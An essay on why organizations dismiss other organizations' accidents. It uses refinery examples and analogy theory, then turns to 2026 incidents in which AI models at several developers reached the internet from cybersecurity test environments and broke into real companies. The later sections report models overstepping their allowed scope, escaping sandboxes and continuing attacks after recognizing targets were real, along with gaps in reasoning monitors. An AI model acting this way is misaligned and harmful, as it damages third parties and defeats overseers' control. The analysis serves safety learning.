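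An experiment could go further by randomly sending similar sites one of two versions of the report. One version would name the company, the country and the make of the equipment, and the other would describe only how the accident happened. If the details encourage people to dismiss the accident, fewer of the sites that received the first version should check their own equipment. The researchers would have to count checks and repairs rather than accidents. At Madsen's rate of one fatal accident per mine every 250 years, 1,000 mines would have only about 20 fatal accidents in five years, far too few to detect an effect of 3 per cent.

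## When is a difference a good reason to set an accident aside?

To tell whether people were wrong to dismiss a particular accident, someone has to judge whether the differences they pointed to would have protected them. Accident rates cannot show this. Woods's rule against discarding events that look different on the surface leaves little room for such judgements. But no organization can investigate every accident, so people need a way to tell a surface difference from one that would have prevented the accident.

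### Woods's rule and its costs

In psychology, *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things, even if they have little else in common. For example, a hospital and a refinery share almost no equipment. But suppose a second nurse checks a dose by reading the first nurse's notes, and a refinery alarm takes its reading from the gauge it should be checking. Each check fails whenever the source it relies on is wrong, and a refinery engineer could learn this from the hospital.

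In his statement to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, Woods asked how any organization could "operate within reasonable parameters" if it always sacrificed schedule and efficiency in response to uncertain warning signs. He wanted NASA to recognize when and where to make targeted investments in safety rather than act on every event, but the rule does not help anyone choose those targets.

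Some differences are good reasons to set an accident aside because they make the same kind of accident impossible. A site that stores no flammable liquid cannot have a flammable-liquid fire, even if its managers resemble those of a refinery that burned down.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from an accident they take seriously. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) point out that rare events are hard to learn from because organizations have so little experience of them. They describe how organizations balance agreeing on an interpretation against getting it right, and warn that the methods they observed guarantee neither. Dawes (1999) adds that people readily find a causal story about a single incident convincing. A refinery manager might read that a competitor's night crew missed an overflowing tank, and double their own night crew. If the competitor's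 crew missed the overflow because a gauge had stuck, extra workers would have read the same wrong number.

Some evidence of this kind of mistake comes from business. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, a study of American bank mergers, found that the more highly managers rated the success of their earlier acquisitions, the worse their next merger performed, and that this effect grew stronger with experience. Mergers are not accidents, and these managers were judging their own decisions, so the finding is little help in estimating how often people misread other organizations' accidents. But it does show that people can become more confident in a mistaken lesson as they repeat a rare and complicated task.

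### A test from the philosophy of analogy

"It happened there, so it could happen here" is an argument by analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, irrelevant similarities and differences should not count at all in such an argument, but textbooks often advise that more similarities make it stronger and more differences make it weaker. People who dismiss an accident with a long list of differences are in effect following that advice.

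A legal example shows why counting similarities and differences fails. In 1932 the House of Lords found the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in it. The court reasoned that manufacturers owe reasonable care to consumers who cannot examine the product first. A later judgment extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about the defects. A lift has almost nothing in common with a bottle of ginger beer and much more with a crane, but one difference, the chance to inspect the crane, decided the workman's case.

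A difference can even make the feared outcome more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but life is more plausible on that warmer Mars because freezing temperatures work against life. Similarly, an organization that learns of another's accident may lack something that kept that accident from being worse.

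The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that an analogy fails if the two cases differ in an essential property or causal relation. But according to the encyclopedia, which differences are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. For example, a pump's age may be essential if the accident began with a broken pump, but irrelevant if it began with a stuck gauge.

Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. There must be a clear connection in the source case between the known similarities and the outcome. It must also be possible for the same kind of connection to hold in the new case, which requires that there be "no critical disanalogy" between the two. In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) describes the key issue as whether any of the differences play an essential part in that connection. If any do,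 the conclusion may not carry over to the new case.

Bartha was writing about scientific reasoning, so applying his conditions to accidents extends his work. They suit this use because he wanted to know which ideas are worth exploring, and people who hear of an accident elsewhere first need to know whether it is worth investigating in their own organization. An engineer can apply the conditions by writing out the causal steps of the accident and matching each claimed difference to the step it affects. The engineer then asks whether the difference would have stopped the accident at that step, and what evidence shows that it works at their own site. A difference is critical if it would have prevented the accident in the engineer's organization, or made it much less likely there.

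### Three differences at one refinery

In the competitor's tank fire, the level gauge stuck, so the alarm that relied on it didn't sound. Suppose this happened at night, while a pipeline delivery was filling the tank. The crew saw nothing unusual on their screens and let the pumps run. Petrol spilled over the top, and a spark ignited the vapour. The manager of the refinery that hears about the accident claims that their own site differs in three ways.

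| Claimed difference | Step it affects | Would it have broken the chain? | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer pumps | Filling the tank | No, because the competitor's pumps worked | None would help |
| Larger night crew | Noticing that the tank is full | Only if someone measures the level at the tank itself | Records of measurements during night deliveries |
| A separate switch that closes the inlet valve | Stopping the flow | Yes, if the switch and the valve both work | A recent test of the whole system, from switch to valve |

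If the newer pumps also fill the tank faster, they make the accident slightly more likely, because the crew has less time to notice that something is wrong.

The larger crew is harder to assess. Ten people watching the same screen are no better protected than four, but one person who walks out and measures the level could prevent the fire. The manager should therefore find out what the crew does during a delivery rather than just count the people on duty.

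Only the separate switch is likely to be a critical difference, and its presence on a drawing is weak evidence that it would prevent the same accident. Someone may have bypassed it during maintenance, or the valve may have rusted open. If the switch shares a power supply with the gauge, one electrical fault could disable both.

The test depends on a good account of the accident. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* criticizes Bartha's model for relying on ambiguous terms such as "essential", "relevant" and "critical", and for not showing how to combine its criteria into a precise conclusion. Writing out the causal steps makes "critical" more definite, but two engineers may still write different steps. If the accident report attributes the accident to the crew's inattention and never mentions the gauge, the larger night crew will look like a much better defence than it is. When a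 report has this little detail, the engineer can write out several plausible versions of the accident and check whether the claimed difference would have stopped each one.

### How much confidence is enough?

Even a critical difference leaves some risk, because the people who rely on it may be wrong about it. Suppose that the refinery's yearly risk of such a fire is 0.1 per cent if the switch protects the tank and 2 per cent if it does not. The manager is 90 per cent confident that it does. The expected yearly risk is then:

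0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.29%

The manager is probably right that the switch works, but the expected risk is still nearly three times what it would be if the switch were certain to work. More than two thirds of that risk comes from the one chance in ten that it doesn't.

| Confidence that the switch protects the tank | Expected yearly risk | Compared with a working switch |
|---|---|---|
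| 50% | 1.05% | 10.5 times |
| 80% | 0.48% | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 0.29% | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 0.195% | Just under twice |
| 99% | 0.119% | 1.2 times |

If c is the manager's confidence, the expected risk is c × 0.1% + (1 − c) × 2%. This is below 0.2 per cent, twice the protected figure, only when c is above 1.8 ÷ 1.9, or about 95 per cent.

The confidence needed depends on how much protection the difference provides. If the risk without the switch were only 0.5 per cent, the manager would need just over 75 per cent confidence to keep the expected risk below the same limit. If it were 10 per cent, the manager would need about 99 per cent. People therefore need better evidence for a safeguard the more they depend on it, even though they may feel safest about a strong one.

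The same arithmetic gives the value of testing the switch. If the fire would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $290,000 a year at 90 per cent confidence that the switch works, and $100,000 a year if it certainly works. A reliable test, with a repair if the switch fails, would be worth up to $190,000 in the first year, less the expected cost of the repair. Testing one switch and valve should cost far less than that.

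Managers rarely know these risks so precisely, and the figures here are only an illustration. A manager can also claim to be 99 per cent confident just to get the answer they want. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes people say how sure they are, so a colleague can ask what the number is based on.

### How the accident began and what it exposed

Suppose the test shows that the switch works. The manager can fairly conclude that the same overflow is very unlikely at this refinery. But the accident also exposed a more general weakness, because the competitor's engineers had accepted an alarm that depended on the instrument it was meant to check. This refinery may have the same arrangement on a boiler or pressure vessel with no separate switch.

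The manager therefore needs to apply the test twice, once to the accident as it happened and once to the weakness behind it. A difference in how the accident began may be critical to the first test but irrelevant to the second, since the working switch on the tank does not protect the boiler.

Deciding how generally to describe the weakness is harder. "A gauge stuck on a petrol tank" is too narrow, because it leaves out the boiler. "The competitor had a poor safety culture" is too broad for people to check in their own organization, and even those who accept it may not know what to do next. "An alarm took its reading from the instrument it should have checked" is more useful, because engineers can check whether any of their own alarms work this way.

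A description at this level also reduces much of the worry about drawing the wrong lessons. The engineers only have to see that an arrangement with shared instruments can fail, and look for it at their own site. They do not have to believe that shared instruments are a common cause of accidents, which one fire could hardly show. If they find none, they have spent little effort and have a much better reason to set the accident aside than the age of their pumps.

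### Who should bear the burden of proof?

If whoever raises an outside accident has to prove that it matters, colleagues can block action just by expressing doubt. Bartha imagines an enthusiastic advocate presenting an analogy to a polite but moderately sceptical critic, and he lets the standard of justification vary with the setting. In a discussion of an accident, however, both people are making a claim about whether it could happen here.

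The first claim is much weaker, so it needs less support. Another textbook guideline in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is more modest. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living creatures because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. A later philosopher, Susan Stebbing, found this "not unplausible" because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the planets.

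Mill's objection has some force when an accident report gives little detail, because nobody can show that a poorly understood accident could happen in their own organization. But for the same reason, it is at least as hard to show that it could not.

It is fair to split the burden of proof. Whoever raises the accident should describe a plausible chain of causes and name a place in the receiving organization where it could occur. This keeps people from demanding an investigation of everything they read. Anyone who then dismisses the accident because of a difference should provide evidence that the difference protects the organization. In the refinery, the manager can ask for the switch's test records in an afternoon, whereas an outsider may never see them.

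Woods also thought it dangerous to wait for overwhelming evidence. He told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that people should start by assuming that risks are changing or that they have missed evidence.

An organization could require more confidence before setting an accident aside when the possible harm is greater, and less when checking takes more time or money. By this standard, a test that takes an afternoon is easy to justify when a fire could kill people, but a six-month shutdown to rule out a minor spill is not. Production managers could object that nobody can prove an accident impossible, and that a determined safety officer could always ask for one more test. They would be right if the standard were certainty, but their objection is much weaker against this one.

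Woods also warned of a problem with safety staff that he called "cold water and an empty gun". They raise questions that stop production, but have little to offer when managers ask how to resolve the concern and still meet their targets. If this happens often, managers may learn to avoid the safety staff instead of answering them. Managers are more likely to listen to a safety officer who raises the tank fire and brings a procedure for testing the switch.

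### The cost of false alarms

Here, a false alarm is an accident at another organization that people investigate and find irrelevant. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an American association of workplace health and safety professionals, notes that it is surprisingly difficult to tell warnings from false alarms, even after an accident. It describes two opposite mistakes that people make about a series of near misses. Safety professionals tend to think that an accident is overdue, as a gambler might think a roulette number is due because it has not come up all night. Other people conclude that near misses will never become accidents. Either mistake could distort how people read a run of accidents at other companies. A refinery's risk depends on its own gauges and switches, not on whether an accident seems due.

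False alarms take up time that people could spend on real hazards. Suppose a refinery receives 200 accident reports a year, and a full investigation of each takes three working days. Investigating all of them would take 600 days, or nearly a year's work for three engineers. If someone instead spends an hour on each report and fully investigates only 20, the total falls to about 85 days. But that person will probably dismiss the other 180, and some of those dismissals may be wrong.

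Unnecessary changes can also do harm. If the refinery adds an alarm after every accident it reads about, operators may start to ignore alarms, including those that signal real danger.

An organization is likely to face more criticism for a missed warning than for a wasted investigation. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, writes in CARR's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010) that people will always tend to be disappointed in their foresight, and to assign blame afterwards when someone appears to have ignored a warning. This could push managers to investigate everything, or to produce paperwork that only looks like an investigation.

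It would be fairer to judge a dismissal by the evidence people had when they made it than by whether an accident followed. If managers are rightly 99 per cent sure that each of 100 differences will protect them, about one will still fail. An accident after a dismissal therefore does not show that the manager was differencing. The evidence for differencing would be stronger if the file contained only a remark about newer pumps.

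A good reason for dismissing an accident can also stop being true. The refinery manager may have been right about the switch in March, but would be wrong by September if a maintenance crew had bypassed it over the summer and forgotten to reconnect it.

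## Do competing AI developers show the pattern?

In July 2026, several AI companies had to judge whether a rival's accident could happen to them. On 21 July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its AI models had escaped a closed test and broken into another company, Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models and data. Competitors were running similar tests. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had acknowledged that their own models had also broken into real companies. The companies' actions and statements in those months are probably the best public evidence of how AI developers treat each other's accidents.

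### From one disclosure to four

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack to learn which safeguards it will need. Testers often give it an invented company to attack on a closed network. They also switch off many of the public version's protections, because those would hide what the model can do. Such a test is safe only if the model cannot reach the internet.

OpenAI's models had no direct connection to the internet. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in other software to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The company called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI started the investigation that led staff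 to their own models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, Claude had reached the internet and broken into a real organization. All three happened in tests that involved Irregular, an outside company that checks AI models for security risks.

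Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company during a test. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* first reported the story, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google confirmed on 18 September a *Wall Street Journal* report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Meta and Google, like Anthropic, said that the tests had involved Irregular.

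| Company | When the break-ins happened | How the company found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | An internal alert, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion | OpenAI announced it on 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April, with another case in January | It searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic announced them on 30 July and 9 September |
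| Meta | Reportedly May | Irregular says it told the affected companies in late July | Meta confirmed a press report on 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular told it at the end of July | Google confirmed a press report on 18 September |

It is not clear when Meta and Google began to look. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) dates Irregular's report to Google to the end of July, and The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta was investigating in early August. Neither company seems to have said publicly whether it searched its own records in the week after OpenAI's announcement. They may have searched and found nothing, or first heard of the problem from their contractor.

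Irregular probably learned of the problem from Anthropic. Anthropic says that neither company had known the test machines could reach the internet, and that it notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular then told its other customers within days. If events happened in that order, OpenAI's announcement led to the discovery of a serious fault in three rivals' tests in less than two weeks, although only Anthropic is known to have looked for one.

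*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular said the break-ins at all four companies were part of the same issue. In OpenAI's case, this must refer to incidents other than the Hugging Face break-in, because that one began in an internal test where the models had to get onto the internet on their own.

### Why Anthropic's search counts against differencing

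Anthropic could have cited many differences if it had wanted to dismiss OpenAI's accident. OpenAI ran the test itself, the flaw was in a particular piece of software, and one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Someone at Anthropic could have checked whether the company used the same software and looked no further.

The reviewers instead looked for any sign that Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. Staff could check for this, and it covered faults other than OpenAI's. Someone had left the connection open by mistake, so Claude had not needed to break out. A search for OpenAI's software flaw alone would probably have missed all three incidents.

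The scale of the search also mattered, because the three incidents involved only six of 141,006 runs. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 runs at random, it would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six, and staff would most likely have concluded in good faith that Anthropic did not share OpenAI's problem.

Even the larger search was incomplete. On 9 September Anthropic announced a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the July review had missed a set of test sessions. Anthropic blamed the omission on its hurry to publish and its reliance on an AI system to find the relevant records, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found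 no further case as serious as these four.

So a company can take a rival's accident seriously and still wrongly conclude that it has found everything. Anthropic's search was also late. Gold points out in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies' systems during testing* that Anthropic noticed the break-ins only because of its rival's announcement. Nobody had read the warnings that Anthropic's own tests had been producing since January.

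Other reactions at the time also emphasized similarities between developers. Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. OpenAI wrote in August that the events pointed to risks that "extend beyond OpenAI". Daily Sabah reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs a competing AI laboratory, responded to Anthropic's news by predicting that "this will happen frequently as AI becomes smarter and more agentic". He did not contrast his own models with Anthropic's in that remark, although it does not show that his engineers checked their tests.

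### "Otherwise quite different"

Anthropic ended its July statement with a comparison that reads much more like differencing. After praising OpenAI for publishing its report, it wrote that "the incidents are otherwise quite different" and gave four reasons. The table applies the critical-difference test to each reason.

| Difference that Anthropic named | Step it affects | Would it have prevented the break-ins? |
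|---|---|---|
| Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its own records | None, because the review came months later | No |
| The connection to the internet was already open, so Claude did not break out | Reaching the internet | No, it made this step easier |
| The incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access | Attacking real systems | No, but it affects what needs fixing |
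| The newest model stopped when it found that its target was real | Continuing the attack | Only in part, because it had already broken in |

None of the four differences is critical. The first is Anthropic's behavior afterwards, which deserves credit but protected nobody in April. OpenAI identified its break-in much sooner, within about ten days, though Hugging Face's public announcement helped.

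The open connection is the difference that journalists repeated most. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". This difference matters for judging how determined or capable the models were, because finding an unknown flaw takes much more skill than using an existing connection. But Anthropic's version is hardly more comforting for someone trying to prevent the next break-in. According to Anthropic, Claude got into the organizations' systems with basic techniques, which means that a model does not need exceptional skill to do harm.

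The third difference is the most debatable. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model that connects it to its tools, and alignment is how well a model's behavior matches its developers' intentions. The argument is that Claude attacked real companies because the testers had set it a hacking exercise and wrongly told it that everything it could reach was simulated. A person given the same instructions might have made the same mistake.

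But in all four runs of the most serious incident, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and this did not make it stop. By September Anthropic's own assessment had also become harsher. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* reports that the company had identified two problems that recurred to varying degrees. One was "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and the other was "recklessness" in the narrow pursuit of a task. These are faults in the models, and correcting the network settings would not remove them.

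The July statement had allowed for this change. It said that the line between the two kinds of failure was not perfectly sharp, and that one model's conduct was less than ideal whatever the model believed about its surroundings. It also warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. The same caution applies to the fourth difference, which is based on one unreleased model stopping once, after it had gone further than Anthropic wanted.

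This would be differencing only if Anthropic used the list to justify a narrow response or none. Anthropic said the differences gave it "cautious optimism", but it had already stopped its hacking tests. It promised wider monitoring of test records and stricter checks on contractors, and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It later gave METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, broad access to its records and staff for an investigation. This response was much broader than closing one internet connection. The list probably affected how customers and legislators saw Anthropic more than it affected what its engineers did.

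### The contractor's mistake

In a brief statement, Meta likened its incident to those at other companies instead of setting it apart. It said its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to The Star. But the comparison hardly made Meta look more responsible, because it suggested that the company had suffered a common misfortune. Meta also placed the cause outside the company, in "a misconfiguration by Irregular", as Willison (2026) quotes it.

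Meta also distinguished its case from OpenAI's. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Meta's position that its model neither escaped a secure test nor carried out an advanced attack. This position is hard to assess because Meta said so little. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". One of Mann's sources said that the model had changed the other company's internal systems, which would make the case more serious than the statement suggests.

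Blaming the contractor, Irregular, is a weak way to set the accident apart, because the developers shared that contractor. For a company that never used Irregular, the difference could be real, but the company would still have to explain why its own staff could not make the same mistake. Keeping the work in-house is not sufficient protection, since OpenAI's accident happened in an internal test. Anthropic acknowledged that either it or Irregular could have caught the error by checking the connections before the tests or by watching the runs live.

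The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta, dated 7 August, that rejected "misconfigurations" with testing partners as an excuse, calling them "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". The letter called for federal rules on tests and disclosure, which would apply regardless of who had set up the network.

Constantin takes a different view, arguing that one faulty test environment is a problem of managing suppliers, whereas four companies losing control of their models would be evidence of what the models can do. This usefully corrects the impression that AI models had broken out of four well-built tests, but it also gives developers who use other suppliers an easy reason to ignore the episode. Supplier management explains why the models could reach the internet, but not why some of them carried on despite evidence that they had reached real companies.

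Google did not regard Gemini's intrusions into three companies as misalignment, because the model stopped once it found that the companies were real, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. "In all three of these instances, the model stopped," said Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, in Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*. Engadget also reports that Google thought the incidents did not call for a public announcement, since they had caused the companies no harm.

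If Google's account is accurate, stopping is a real safeguard that limited the damage. But the model stopped only after entering each company's systems, so this difference would not prevent another break-in. Google did act on the incidents by telling the three companies what had happened and working with Irregular on new testing procedures.

Google's stated reasons are poor evidence of differencing by Google as a receiving organization, because they explain why it kept quiet, not why OpenAI's or Anthropic's accident was irrelevant to it. Its silence did make it harder for others to learn. One of Google's tests used an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one. On 30 July, Anthropic had described the same coincidence in one of its own tests. If Google had published its case in August, other developers would have known that this could happen more than once and that they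 should check the names in their own tests.

### The weakness they shared

In their statements, the companies mostly compare how the models reached the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic look much more alike when compared on what made the accidents possible. Both had removed protections to measure what their models could do, and neither had replaced those protections with enough supervision.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. In OpenAI's retrospective trial, the version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that watching its test records in real time would have exposed its problem sooner. A developer would therefore have good reason to set both accidents aside if it had confirmed by testing that its machines could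 not reach the internet and had a monitor running that could stop a test at once, but not merely because its models' skill, its contractor or its intentions were different.

OpenAI had trouble learning from its own earlier events too. In late May, seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of its teams saw models gaining forbidden internet access. On 5 July the security team opened an incident after a related fault, closed the weaknesses it knew about and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not grasp the significance of the earlier signs. This was mainly a failure to pass on and interpret information. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI compared the May events with the July ones and dismissed the earlier ones as too different to matter.

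### Limits of the public record

The summer's events are a small sample. Three of the four companies traced their incidents to the same contractor's tests, so the events are closer to two independent cases than to four. The companies also wrote their statements for customers, regulators and investors. In private they may have been more careful than they sounded, as United Airlines was after the Lion Air crash, or less careful.

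The most complete kind of differencing would also leave no public trace. A developer that read about OpenAI's accident on 21 July, decided that its own tests were better designed and never looked for similar incidents would have had nothing to announce. Jeffrey Ladish, the head of Palisade Research, which studies how well AI systems can hack, told Reuters in July that he suspected other leading companies had incidents that they had not detected or disclosed, according to Daily Sabah. Meta and Google soon proved him right, but there is no way to count the companies that never checked. There also appears to be no systematic study of how AI developers respond to one another's accidents.

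### Accidents as selling points

Competition gives AI developers a motive that NASA's managers did not have. Boeing and United could lose customers after an accident, but AI companies also compete openly over whose product is safer. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, note that a reputation for safety may earn a company a "trust premium" with customers, business partners and job applicants. A company can therefore benefit from a rival's accident, but only if it can show that it is different. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026, so each had a strong interest in how investors ranked them.

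Comparisons of this kind soon appeared in the press. ETV Bharat reported that, unlike Gemini, Claude had not stopped when it realized it was in real companies' systems. One Claude model did continue, but another stopped. Such coverage turned small differences in how models behaved in a handful of runs into a ranking of the companies.

Competition can also reward candour. Anthropic announced three break-ins that at least two of the victims had not noticed, which would be odd if it cared only about looking better than its rivals. It may have expected to gain more trust than it lost by reporting the incidents, or to lose much more if someone else revealed them. Google's experience suggests that the second expectation was reasonable. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, relaying *The Guardian*, contrasted Google's silence with the voluntary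 disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI.

Rivals may also discount an accident because they distrust the company reporting it. The break-in was real, and Hugging Face reported it before OpenAI did. But OpenAI's first announcement described it as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and some readers took the announcement for an advertisement. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. People at a competing company who agreed with him could conclude that OpenAI was exaggerating and that there was little to learn.

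### Differences that nobody can check

Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether a claimed difference between organizations is real. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were asking OpenAI for details of the break-in, including how the model had rationalized its behaviour, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, five weeks after its first announcement.

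To start looking, Anthropic only needed to know that models had reached the internet from a closed test. To argue convincingly that its own models were different, it would have needed more detail. Comparing how two models behave under pressure requires knowing how each company trained its model, which protections were off and what the instructions said. Competitors treat much of this information as a trade secret.

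Outsiders are even less able to check these accounts, because the Claude model that stopped was an internal research model that the public could not use, and Google did not reveal which Gemini model had stopped. They had to take the most reassuring difference in each account on trust. METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff could allow a check of Anthropic's account, but it would not show whether a rival's model would have stopped in the same situation.

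Companies can also choose which of their accidents others hear about. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it. A developer cannot compare its own situation with an accident it has never heard of, and the accidents that become public may not be typical.

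### When a rival's weaker safeguards count

AI companies have also written comparisons with rivals into their safety policies. These policies state which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what safeguards it will apply if a model has them. A marginal-risk clause lets a company judge its risk or safeguards relative to what competitors have released. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with such safety policies in October 2025 referred to marginal risk, explicitly or implicitly.

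| Company and date of policy | What the clause allowed | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lowering safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjusting safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable ones | Confirm the facts rigorously, add no meaningful risk, say so publicly and stay more protective than the other developer |
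| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adjusting security if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security | None in the same passage |

The other three, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, were less direct. Meta counted a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model. Microsoft and Amazon compared what a model added with the tools and information already available. The 2025 wording may no longer apply, because companies revise these policies often. Google, for example, removed a sentence about rivals' conduct within eight months of adding it.

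The case for such clauses is strongest when the danger is deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company may prevent very little by refusing the same request. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, but the argument requires that the terrorist know about the less protected model and be able to switch to it easily. The two models must also be no more useful together than either is alone, which they consider unlikely.

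The argument fails for accidents like those of 2026. Each company's tests create a separate chance of a break-in, and a careless rival does nothing to reduce it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control. A second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. If six companies each ran one, and the risks were independent, the chance would be:

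1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

Each company could truthfully say that it had added only about one percentage point. Small relaxations can build up in the same way. If five developers in turn each raise the accepted level of risk by 10 per cent, the fifth will accept about 60 per cent more risk than the original level.

The clauses also require a company to establish that a competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, though rivals may keep some safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues warn that biases may lead a company to overrate its own safeguards or underrate a competitor's. Overrating its own makes it easier to dismiss a rival's accident, while underrating a rival's makes it easier to justify lowering its own standards, because the rival appears to have done so already.

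In the passages that Williams and colleagues quote, a company can use a rival's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own, but no clause requires it to strengthen them after a rival's accident or to match a rival with better protections. By contrast, European transport regulators apply a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it reduce safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

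OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer sets a minimum for its safeguards, but that minimum is low if the other developer is careless. Google's policy also made the reasonable point that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". A company could use that as a reason to wait for its rivals or to urge them to do more.

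Developers have not followed this one-way pattern in practice. Williams and colleagues report no company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped its hacking tests within two days of a rival's announcement, though the clause in its 2025 policy would not have required it to.

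## What counters it?

Anthropic searched its records voluntarily after OpenAI's accident. In older industries, regulators and managers have tried to make that kind of response routine, and AI developers have begun to use similar methods. Accident statistics support a few of these methods, although other explanations for the good results are hard to rule out. The case for the rest rests largely on judgement.

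### Answering every accident in writing

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required the owners of American nuclear plants to learn from events at other plants as well as their own. Its 1982 letter to them, *Use of INPO SEE-IN Program*, explains that owners had to make sure someone screened every event in the industry to see whether it applied to their plant. American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, and reading them all would have been very expensive for each company.

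The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, took over the first round of screening. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN)* (1982) puts the number of reports at about 5,000 a year, up from 900 in 1973, partly because of stricter reporting rules. INPO's reviewers sorted the reports into three categories.

| Category | Examples from INPO's screening sheet | What INPO did next |
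|---|---|---|
| Significant | A common cause disables two components; staff make an error because they fundamentally misunderstand the plant; the event could have been worse under other conditions | Sent plants an early report and began a detailed analysis |
| Conditionally significant | A design defect causes a failure; the same problem keeps recurring | Investigated further, then moved the event to another category |
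| Not significant | One part fails in a system that has a backup; a seal leaks slightly | Had a second reviewer check the event independently |

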